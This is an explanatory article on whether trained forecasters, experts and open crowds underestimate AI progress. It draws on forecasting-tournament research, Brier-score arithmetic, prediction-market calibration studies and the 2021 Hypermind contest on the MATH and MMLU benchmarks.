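# Status quo bias in trained forecasters' predictions of AI progress

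## Trained forecasters and what a bias toward no change means

Status quo bias in forecasting is a systematic tendency to predict less change than occurs. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because forecasters with outstanding records have several times given low odds to results that AI systems went on to achieve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a panel of such forecasters in 2022 gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students, as early as July 2025, when it did so.

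One such result proves little, because an event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 tries. A forecaster who gave it that probability would have been right about the odds even if it happened. Repeated misses in the same direction would be harder to attribute to luck. They could come from ignorance of AI, or from a general habit of expecting the world to stay roughly as it is.

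### Superforecasters, domain experts and open crowds

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events, and the project won by a wide margin every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of the project's volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

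The project picked its best forecasters by results. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first round. The tournament began with 2,246 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to twelve conditions, which differed in the training people received and in how much they saw of one another's forecasts. They measured accuracy by Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores were better. After a year the researchers took the five best performers from each condition and put all 60 into five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters, and the project described them as the top 2%.

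Superforecasters remained accurate in the second year, when their forecasts from the first week of a question had an average Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.40 for trained members of ordinary teams. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. If their first-year success had been mostly luck, their scores should have fallen back toward the average, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports no such decline two years in a row. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

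The 2% cutoff for superforecasters is arbitrary. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a blog post about Tetlock's popular book on the subject, points out that two percent of any group will be in its top two percent, and that nothing in the data suggests a natural gap between these people and the rest. A superforecaster is someone near the top of a continuous ranking, and that ranking came from one kind of question.

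The training is worth a closer look, because it bears directly on how much change a forecaster expects. It took about 45 minutes. In the first year the project tried out two versions, and the one that taught people to imagine alternative futures also warned them against "overpredicting change", as Mellers and colleagues describe it. The other version taught people to begin with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and to ask how often the event had happened in it. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal clash in the South or East China Sea between September and the end of December 2011. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the frequency of such clashes in past four-month periods, and lowered the figure as the weeks went by. (On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the low forecasts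 scored badly.)

In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tracked the effects of the training over all four years. Trained forecasters outperformed untrained ones by 6% to 12% each year. Forecasters also ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used, and using reference classes was correlated with the best scores. This may be because forecasters used them more often on easier questions.

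But the second version of the training also taught forecasters to extrapolate over time when the quantity was continuous, as a score on an AI test is. For a rising score, a graduate of the full course therefore had one lesson that favored a cautious forecast and another that favored continuing the trend. The training also cannot fully explain how superforecasters think. Four of the twelve original conditions involved no training, so about twenty of the first sixty superforecasters had qualified without it.

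The tournament questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, while many questions about AI run for several years. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, warned that the evidence might not apply to technological progress or to more distant events.

Domain experts, by contrast, are chosen for their knowledge of the field, and nobody checks their forecasting record first. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and which produced the olympiad forecast, brought together 169 people from both groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call the two groups specialists and generalists in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The experts on the same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that began in 2025, include economists and policy researchers as well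 as AI scientists and industry leaders, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. An economist may know a lot about labor markets but little about how language models learn.

Open crowds are not selected for skill or knowledge. Anyone can sign up to the forecasting website Metaculus and submit a probability, though its users may well include very good forecasters. The site publishes a community prediction, which it describes as the median of its users' forecasts, weighted by recency.

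Members of a group can also disagree widely without the group's forecast showing it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent comparisons between people and AI systems define superforecaster-level performance by the pooled predictions of several expert forecasters. A pooled forecast is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, but it gives little idea of what the boldest member of the panel thought.

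### Two meanings of status quo bias

In decision research, "status quo bias" has an older meaning. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and Harvard. In one problem, some students read that they had inherited a sum of money and had to choose among four investments. Others read that they had inherited a portfolio with a large part already in one of the four, and that switching would cost next to nothing. A person with settled preferences should choose the same investment either way, but across the questionnaire, people favored an option more often when it was the one they already had. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that an effect of this size would give an incumbent a 59% to 41% victory in an election that would otherwise be tied.

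Status quo bias in decision-making concerns what people choose, while the forecasting error concerns what they believe will happen. People can expect outcomes they don't want. A diplomat who longs for a peace treaty may give it a 5% chance, and a programmer who would much prefer AI to stay mediocre may predict that it will improve fast. The forecasting error can also be tested in a way the other bias can't, by eventually comparing the prediction with the outcome. The low odds that forecasters gave to AI results may reflect mistaken beliefs, but they don't show that the forecasters wanted AI to stand still.

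Predicting no change is often the best available forecast. In *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a Good Judgment Project participant discussed a blogger's observation that favoring the status quo outcome would beat most other forecasters. The participant found that this made sense for the project's questions, many of which concerned dramatic possibilities then in the news. Forecasts are biased toward no change only if they repeatedly underestimate change by more than chance would explain.

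### Reading a forecast of a test score

Much of the evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A system that answers 130 of 500 questions correctly scores 26%. The state of the art is the best score any system has reached by a given date. If the only other systems have scored 19% and 22%, the state of the art is 26%. The state of the art can rise or stay the same, but it cannot fall, so a forecaster who predicts no change will be either exactly right or too low.

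Two benchmarks come up often. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the system must produce its own final answer to each. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine.

Careful forecasters give more than one number for a future score. They spread their probability over the possible results, and the whole spread is a probability distribution. Suppose the state of the art is 26% and a forecaster divides up next year's possibilities like this:

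| Score next year | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 28% | 10% |
| 28% to 35% | 40% |
| 35% to 45% | 30% |
| 45% to 60% | 15% |
| Above 60% | 5% |

The median is the score with half of the probability on each side of it, here 35%. News reports tend to quote only this figure, which can be unfair to a forecaster who was openly unsure. A better measure of surprise is the forecast percentile, the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below the value that occurred. A result of 45% would fall at the 80th percentile (10 + 40 + 30), and a result of 60% would fall at the 95th.

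Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When the Metaculus community gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. The same check works for distributions. Over 40 independent questions, a well-calibrated forecaster should see about two results above the 95th percentile of their forecasts and about two below the 5th. If eight land above and eight below, the distributions were too narrow, which is overconfidence. If ten land above and none below, the distributions were too low. Only the lopsided pattern would suggest a bias toward too little change, and a handful of questions cannot establish it.

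### Holding the level, the rate or the process fixed

"No change" is ambiguous. A forecaster may assume that a quantity will stay at its current level, that it will keep changing at its current rate, or only that the process behind the change will continue as before, even if the rate varies.

An invented benchmark illustrates the difference. Suppose the state of the art was 5% in year 1, 8% in year 2, 14% in year 3 and 26% in year 4, so the yearly gains were 3, 6 and 12 points. The gains doubled because developers doubled their spending on training each year, and every dollar bought the same improvement. What should a forecaster expect in year 5?

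| What stays the same | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The level | 26% | 26% |
| The rate, in percentage points | 38% | 50% |
| The rate, in log-odds | 43% | 62% |
| The process (spending doubles, so gains double) | 50% | 98% |

The first row is a no-change forecast in the strict sense. The second adds another 12 points each year. In the story behind the numbers, gains stay at 12 points only if developers stop increasing their spending, so this forecast predicts a change in the process even though it looks modest and neutral. The fourth row assumes spending keeps doubling, which yields gains of 24 and then 48 points.

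The third row is included because percentages are hard to extrapolate near 0% and 100%. One more doubling after year 6 would put the score at 194%, so the simple version of the fourth forecast must eventually fail. A common remedy is to work in log-odds. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale, the rise from 50% to 73% is about as large as the rise from 73% to 88%, and steady progress never takes a score past 100%. The last step in the invented series, from 14% to 26%, is 0.77 in log-odds. Another step of that size leads to 43%, five points above the forecast that adds the same number of percentage points. Both are meant to continue the recent trend, but they differ because extrapolating a trend always requires choosing a scale.

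All four rows can be wrong at once. If somebody discovers a much better training method in year 5, the score may jump to 70%, which no rule based only on the four past scores would have produced. Or the money may run out and the score may stay at 27%.

These differences affect what we can infer about a forecaster from a low forecast. Suppose the year 5 result is 50%. A forecaster who predicted 27% expected almost no change, while one who predicted 38% expected the largest gain so far to repeat and was still 12 points too low. Both underestimated change, but the first could have cut the error from 23 points to 12 just by assuming the previous year's gain would repeat. To do better, the second would have needed to know something about how AI developers were spending their money.

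## How well expecting no change works in geopolitics

Long before the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock studied whether political experts could beat forecasting rules simple enough to run on a calculator. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that highly respected analysts in the 1980s disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would come next. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, checked them against events, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

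### Experts against simple rules

Most of the questions offered three possible futures. For example, a country's economic growth might stay in its recent range, rise above it or fall below it, and each expert divided 100% among the three. Tetlock also used mechanical rules to forecast the same questions. One rule gave each future a probability of one third. Another gave each future its overall frequency across the cases in the study, so its forecast was the same for every country. Other rules predicted that each country's recent course would continue.

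The experts were about as accurate as a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability, which requires no knowledge, and less accurate than rules that predicted each country's recent course would continue.

The rules that won Tetlock's comparison extrapolated from the past. They forecast no change for a country that had been stable and further decline for one that had long been declining. The comparison therefore supports preferring simple rules to experts' detailed stories, but it supports expecting no change only where little has been changing lately.

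The Good Judgment Project's advice to start from the base rate, or how often similar events have happened in the past, can also lead forecasters to predict change. If four of a country's last five finance ministers lost their jobs within a year, the base rate for the sixth is 80%. The training favored cautious forecasts on most of the tournament's questions because of what they asked about. They included whether a given ruler would be overthrown and how likely an armed conflict was, according to *Research summary prediction polling*, and most rulers stay in power in most months.

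### What a low base rate is worth

By the summer of 2020, about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus had resolved "yes". This is a rough count by Anthony Aguirre, one of the site's founders, quoted by Dubrawski in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is an imperfect measure of how often the status quo holds, because "yes" can also mean that nothing changed, as when a question asks whether a president will still be in office in December. But people mostly write questions about possible changes, so a 70% share of "no" suggests that the status quo usually holds.

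The Brier score can show how much knowing the base rate improves forecasts. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 10% of events happen and a forecaster always says 10%. On nine questions out of ten, the forecaster is off by 0.1 and scores 0.01. On the tenth, the forecaster is off by 0.9 and scores 0.81. The average is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10, or 0.09. Someone who always says 50% is off by 0.5 on every question and scores 0.25.

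Now suppose that the world changes and 60% of events happen, while the forecaster goes on saying 10%.

| Share of events that happen | Forecast on every question | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.49 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |

The habit that scored 0.16 better than coin-flipping now scores 0.24 worse. In general, if a fraction f of events happen and the forecaster always says q, the average score is f(1−f) + (q−f)². The first term is the lowest score any constant forecast can get, and the second is the penalty for choosing the wrong constant. Because the penalty is squared, a slightly outdated forecast adds very little to the score. A forecaster who still says 10% when the frequency has risen to 15% scores only 0.0025 points worse per question, which would be very hard to notice in a track record.

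(These figures look worse than they should beside the superforecasters' average of 0.25 in the IARPA tournament. The Good Judgment Project used an older version of the score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together and so comes out twice as high. On the scale used here, the superforecasters scored about 0.125.)

Metaculus went through a milder version of this change in 2020. By Aguirre's count, 54% of its yes-or-no questions resolved "yes" between March 1 and July 10, as did 62% of those about the pandemic. A forecaster who gave every question the historical frequency of 30% would have scored 0.21 in normal times but about 0.31 in those four months, which is worse than someone who said 50% to everything.

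Of course, good forecasters don't give every question the same probability. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects to judging forecasts by calibration alone, and uses sports to explain why. In a sport without draws, half of all teams playing on a given day will win, so saying 50% about every team is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. The Brier score also rewards sorting the likely events from the unlikely ones. It splits into three terms:

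Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is again f(1−f), which depends only on the questions. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability happened. Resolution measures how far these frequencies lie from the overall frequency.

If 10 of 100 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who gives every question 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09. A second forecaster gives 40% to 20 questions that seem risky and 2.5% to the other 80. If eight of the risky events and two of the others happen, the second forecaster gets a better score of 0.0675. Both forecasters' probabilities match how often the events happened, so the improvement comes entirely from resolution.

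Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that Metaculus' professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 points on a set of mostly geopolitical questions. In an older study of sports, prediction markets beat the same baseline by only 0.04. The post suggests that sports leagues work hard to keep games close, whereas some geopolitical questions are very easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. If about 30% of the geopolitical questions resolved "yes", as on Metaculus historically, then always saying 30% would account for 0.04 of the 0.13. The rest would have to come from judging which events were more likely than others. So a general expectation that little will happen explains some of skilled forecasters' success in geopolitics, but probably less than half of it.

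### One million resolved questions

A much larger test appeared in October 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. It uses questions from three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold) and from Metaculus. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a review by researchers from the Good Judgment Project, explains that if a contract that pays $1 trades at $0.60, the price implies a 60% chance of the event. The review adds that the best methods of polling forecasters and pooling their answers often did as well as markets or better.

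A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from a ten-year period, covering twelve domains and made anywhere from hours to years before the answer was known. The study found that the probabilities were "overall highly calibrated", according to its abstract, as quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, reports that good calibration appears early, when information is still scarce. The crowds became more accurate as the deadline approached, mainly because they got better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't.

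There are fewer than a million independent tests, because one election can generate a separate contract for every candidate. Still, the general result is not limited to one platform. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports an average calibration error below one percentage point across 1,141 markets the company Hypermind has run since 2014.

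The exceptions were military conflict, international relations and technology, where the crowds gave events too much probability, and elections, where they gave too little, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report from Israel. The finding on elections has unclear implications for change, since a contract may be a bet on the incumbent or the challenger. In conflict and international relations, though, "yes" usually means that something new has happened, such as an invasion, a treaty or a strike, so the crowds expected too much change and would have scored better by leaning further toward the status quo.

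*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, also found that unlikely outcomes are overpriced and likely ones underpriced when a question has a long time left to run. This holds in every domain. In political markets, prices are too close to 50% at almost any distance from the deadline. The study measures this with a calibration slope, which is 1 when prices are about right and generally above 1 when they are too close to 50%. The slopes for politics ranged from 0.93 to 1.83. Someone who had learned forecasting from these markets would have good reason to lower a long-range forecast of 10%.

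Expecting little change therefore serves forecasters well in geopolitics. If anything, forecasting crowds expect too much change there.

The technology result fits less well with a general bias against change, because it runs in the opposite direction from the forecasters' misses on AI. But the technology category can include phone launches, rocket flights and company announcements as well as AI test scores, and a crowd might overestimate how many products will ship on time while underestimating how fast AI improves. The forecasters also differ, since the study examined open crowds and traders, while the 2.3% forecast for olympiad gold came from a selected panel.

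A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still make large errors in a small domain. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 1,000 events, 900 in geopolitics and 100 in AI. If 63 of the geopolitical events (7%) and 37 of the AI events (37%) happen, the total is 100 out of 1,000, and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. Only a breakdown by subject would show that the geopolitical forecasts were slightly too high and the AI forecasts much too low.

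### The American strike on Iran

In June 2025 President Trump said he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear program. Many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect, while prediction markets put it at 58%, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article cited in Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*. Earlier, after Israel had attacked Iran but before Iran struck back, Polymarket traders gave a 26% chance of an American attack before July, according to Stilwell's *Gamblers on Polymarket predicted the latest Israel-Iran conflict*. On June 22 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

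A forecast of 58% scores 0.18 on this event, and a forecast of 26% scores 0.55. An expert who dismissed the idea and would have given it a 2% chance scores 0.96, close to the worst possible score.

An expert who habitually dismisses dramatic possibilities can still end up with a respectable record, despite being badly wrong about the event that mattered most. Stilwell's list also gives an 8% chance that China would invade Taiwan in 2025 and a 16% chance that a nuclear weapon would detonate somewhere that year. Neither happened. A forecaster who had said 2% on both questions and on Iran would have beaten the market by a total of 0.03 points on the first two and lost to it by 0.41 on Iran. Making up the loss would take about thirteen more such pairs of questions on which nothing happened. The forecaster may well get them, because most geopolitical crises pass without a dramatic outcome.

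The error may lie in choosing the wrong base rate, however, rather than in using one at all. *Revenge of the experts building better conflict predictions*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues that a looming war should be compared with other crises, while most academic statistical models start from normal peacetime. The institute recommends data from the International Crisis Behavior project, which covers crises since the end of the First World War. The project counts a situation as a crisis when leaders perceive a serious threat, have limited time to respond, and face a real possibility of military hostilities.

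The choice of comparison can greatly change a forecaster's starting estimate. Suppose a pair of hostile countries starts fighting in one month out of 500, but one crisis in five ends in fighting. A forecaster who counts months starts at 0.2%, and one who counts crises starts at 20%. Both can say they followed the training, but starting at 0.2% in effect assumes that the present month is an ordinary one, which the news has put in doubt.

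### Low odds and biased odds

The 26% forecast for Iran is not enough by itself to show bias, and neither is the 2.3% forecast for olympiad gold. A low forecast is biased only if similar events happen more often than the forecaster predicts.

Several forecasts together can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are too low. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, one should happen on average, and two or three would be unremarkable. If the 10% were right, four or more would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so it would be reasonable to suspect that the true frequency was higher. However, someone who searched through a hundred well-calibrated forecasters would expect to find about one with a result like that.

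That calculation depends heavily on the questions being unrelated. Many of the Metaculus questions about the pandemic in 2020 depended on the spread of one virus. A forecaster who underestimated that spread in March could have missed dozens of questions in the same direction by July. Counted separately, those misses would look like overwhelming proof that the forecaster habitually expects too little change, but a single mistaken belief about the virus could have caused them all.

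## The 2021 contest on the MATH and MMLU tests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which people forecast how AI would do on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of competition problems that his research group had released earlier that year. The best published score was then 6.9%. The contestants' combined forecast for June 30, 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%.

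### How the contest worked

Steinhardt's group ran the contest through the prediction-market company Hypermind. Contestants forecast the state of the art on each benchmark as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date, and Hypermind combined these into a single forecast.

Two of the four benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. A typical easy MATH problem asks where a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 that passes through (5, 10) crosses the y-axis. The answer is −10. The other two benchmarks tested computer vision. Something Something v2 requires a system to recognize what is happening in short video clips. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how well a system holds up when an attacker slightly alters small pictures to fool it.

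A score counted if the developer had reported it in a paper or through a company's official channels by the deadline, even if the public could not use the system. Developers could not train their systems on the MATH test problems, and for MMLU they could not train specifically on any of the benchmark's data. The organizers later clarified that calculators were not allowed on MATH. Steinhardt had the final say on ambiguous MATH results.

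The prizes totaled $30,000 over four years, with $5,000 for each benchmark and each of two questions about computing power. By Steinhardt's count, 60 to 70 people took part, so the average payout was about $20 per question. It was probably lower in the first year, because only $3,000 was for 2022.

The contestants are better described as an open crowd with some skilled members than as superforecasters, the term used by Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. Hypermind's regulars include professionals who earn money from accurate forecasts, but as far as one prominent contestant could tell, anybody could enter.

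### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The crowd expected the MATH record to almost double in the first year and then reach 21%, 31% and 52% in the following years, so it predicted that scores would rise, and at an increasing rate. The 52% forecast startled Steinhardt when he first saw it. The actual gain in the first year was more than seven times the predicted gain (about four times in log-odds), and the record reached the score forecast for 2025 three years early.

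When the contest opened, the record on MMLU was just under 50%. The crowd expected it to rise seven or eight points by June 2022, but it rose about eighteen. DeepMind's Gopher model passed that forecast in December 2021 with a score of 60.0%. Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, raised the record to 67.5% in March 2022.

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the crowd's 90% intervals, and so above the 95th percentile of its forecasts. On MATH, according to Planned Obsolescence, the crowd considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely. The two vision results were also somewhat away from the middle of the forecasts, but the crowd had given reasonable probability to results in those ranges.

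On four unrelated questions, a well-calibrated crowd would have about a 1.4% chance of seeing at least two results above its 95th percentile. But the MATH and MMLU results were related, because large language models set both records, and someone who underestimated such models would have been too low on both. If the two results had been perfectly correlated, the chance would be about 5%, which is low enough to suggest that the crowd was poorly calibrated but too high to establish it.

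The crowd overestimated progress on CIFAR-10 by 3.8 points, which counts against the idea that it simply expected too little change. Steinhardt took the four results as a worrying sign that AI's abilities were advancing faster than its reliability. The results also suggest that the crowd was mainly wrong about language models, since a general reluctance to forecast change should have pushed all four forecasts down. But one overestimate can't rule out a general reluctance, which may have been noticeable only in language because progress there was better.

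### Minerva and the deadline

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model that Google announced in Dyer and Gur-Ari's *Minerva* (2022) on the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt had heard that the timing was a coincidence.

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, describe how they built Minerva. They started with PaLM, a general-purpose Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which scored 8.8% on MATH. They then trained it further on web pages and research papers full of mathematics, taking care to keep the formulas that programs for collecting web text had often stripped out. Before each problem they showed the model four worked examples, and it wrote out its solution step by step. This brought the score to 33.6%.

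The rest of the gain came from letting the model try each problem 64 times and submitting the most common answer, which raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%. There are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually very few ways to get it right, so correct attempts tend to agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. Even without voting, Minerva's score was far above anything the crowd thought likely.

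The result depended heavily on the deadline. The highest published score before Minerva was 6.9%, so if Google had released Minerva one day later, the official result for 2022 would have been 6.9% and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic about mathematics.

This does not excuse the forecast, however. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tried OpenAI's latest public model on MATH, it scored 19.1%, so AI had already gone well past 12.7%, though no one had published the result. A delay would also have moved the surprise to the following year, for which the crowd had originally forecast 21%. The accident of timing affects how wrong the crowd was about June 2022, but has little bearing on whether it underestimated how soon AI would be good at these problems.

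The researchers who introduced MATH gave a reasonable argument for expecting slow progress. They observed that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size" and that substantial progress would require better algorithms if this continued. Google's measurements support this. The 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a general-purpose model, was more than sixty times as large as the smallest version but scored only 8.8%, compared with 1.5%. Most of Minerva's improvement came from better training material and from voting. A forecaster who extrapolated from model size alone would have predicted the effect of size correctly but badly underestimated the score.

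### Other forecasters expected even less

Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH record from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a particular interest in AI who had finished first in two seasons of another forecasting tournament. Their forecast is a useful check because the contest was open to anyone and had small prizes, so its forecasters might have been careless. Samotsvety thought there was about a one in four chance that the 2026 record would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022. Their forecast for 2022 would presumably have been a good deal lower, though Steinhardt didn't ask for one.

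Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety, entered the Hypermind contest as an individual and published his forecasts at the time. He expected slower progress than the crowd on all four benchmarks. MATH seemed to him extremely challenging, and he doubted the crowd's forecast of more than 50% by 2025. He later called his own MATH prediction "quite poor". (Steinhardt described Lifland as a superforecaster, but Lifland pointed out that he had never been one officially.)

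Lifland nevertheless came 70th out of 146 in the contest's ranking for 2022, slightly better than average, because most of the others had missed badly too. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022* (2022), Lifland blames himself for underestimating how many easy improvements people would find once OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had made language models popular. He also thinks he should have paid more attention to how fast scores had risen on earlier language tests, a base rate that favored rapid change. On one of those tests, SuperGLUE, AI had passed the human score in about a year and a half.

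His wider record suggests another explanation, unrelated to the direction of change. Almost all of his most confident predictions on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus had turned out to be right. But when he had to give a distribution for a number, the outcome landed in the parts he considered least likely more often than it should have, and he concluded that his tails were too short on average. Some of the MATH miss may therefore be ordinary overconfidence about numbers, which would not show up in his record on yes-or-no questions. That would not explain why the middle of his distribution was also much too low.

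Steinhardt thought AI researchers probably expected even less progress than the crowd did. His best evidence was his own reaction in August 2021. He had helped make the MATH benchmark, and he wrote that he was not sure his range for 2025 would have included a score of 50%. He considered himself somewhat more optimistic about progress than the median researcher, and some of his students thought he was much more optimistic. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

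This evidence is weak because none of these researchers had written down a probability, and Steinhardt was relying on conversations and his sense of his colleagues. People who complain that a test is too hard may also be easier to remember than people who expect it to be solved. Steinhardt became more hopeful about experts a year later, when he judged that those in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had done better than its superforecasters. He suspected that experts tried harder when they had to give numbers, and that those who volunteered were already more likely to be right.

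### Could Hypermind's website explain the misses?

Contestants complained about Hypermind's website, which limited how wide a distribution could be. The limit varied from question to question for no obvious reason. Lifland wanted to make all his forecasts wider and asked readers to look mostly at his medians. He also could not draw a distribution with a main hump and a long tail of high scores, which Metaculus allowed.

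A limit on the width of a forecaster's distribution can leave a result outside the 90% interval, but it doesn't move the median. Such a limit could plausibly explain only the MMLU miss. If the crowd's distribution had been a bell curve centered on 57.1%, its 90% interval would have included the result of 67.5% as long as the standard deviation, the usual measure of width, was at least 6.3 points. That much uncertainty about the coming year would not have been outlandish. Lifland estimated a 40% chance that a better tool would have brought the MMLU result inside the interval, at least for his own forecast.

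For MATH, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 23 points. A bell curve that wide, centered on 12.7%, would put nearly 30% of the probability below zero, so the forecast would have needed a lopsided distribution with a long upper tail. Lifland had not reached the width limit on MATH. He said he would have given high scores more weight if he could have drawn such a tail, but he thought it 90% likely that even then 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety used a different tool without these restrictions, and its forecast was also too low.

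Another contestant remembered that Hypermind plotted the current record next to the question, and suspected that this drew the forecasts of people who knew little about AI toward that record. Psychologists call this anchoring. Unlike the width limit, anchoring could lower the median, but the evidence is one person's recollection and a guess about its effect. The crowd forecast a rise from 6.9% to 52% in four years, so it wasn't very strongly anchored to the current record. Anchoring also fits poorly with the CIFAR-10 forecast, which was too high. It may have lowered the MATH forecast by a few points, but there is no reason to think it lowered it by thirty.

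The same contestant wondered whether people had entered forecasts in 2021 and never revised them. Because those forecasts predated Minerva, they would lower the crowd's later predictions. They can't explain the first miss, since a forecast made in August 2021 was supposed to anticipate the next ten months. They could help explain the second year's miss, but changes in the crowd's median provide a partial check. The median forecast for MATH in June 2023 rose from 21% in 2021 to 64.1% by July 2022. A median can hardly move that far unless forecasts carrying most of the weight have changed, so the forecasts that people forgot to update were probably a minority, at least on MATH.

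The remaining possible explanation is money. Twenty dollars pays for very little research, and the fixed prize pool gave contestants a reason to keep their best arguments to themselves. Better pay might have helped, although Samotsvety's forecasters, whom Steinhardt paid well, were not much more accurate.

### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. He and his research group spent an hour on them, and he published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), where "ML" stands for machine learning.

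For MATH, he began with the trend in the record, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would have reached 85.1% after another year at that pace. He expected a slowdown, because other benchmarks had often shown a burst of early gains followed by smaller ones, and guessed that progress would be 60% as fast. That gave 71%. He then listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better way of choosing among its answers or more training on mathematics, and estimated how many points each might add. These estimates also pointed to 71%. He put the chance of no significant progress at 12%. Finally, he looked at the Metaculus community's median, which was 74%, and raised his own to 73%.

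For MMLU, Steinhardt noticed that two existing models had different strengths. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57. Using Minerva for them and Chinchilla for the rest would add (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%. Nobody had built a single model that could do this, but Steinhardt thought there was a 65% chance that somebody would within the year. He allowed for further progress and settled on a median of 82%. Hypermind's median was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that the two existing models could have reached together, and he remarked at the time that it seemed too low.

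| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

OpenAI's GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a version of it that OpenAI researchers trained on mathematical problems set the MATH record. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done a little better than he had, because it expected somewhat more progress and his larger error was underestimating the MMLU result.

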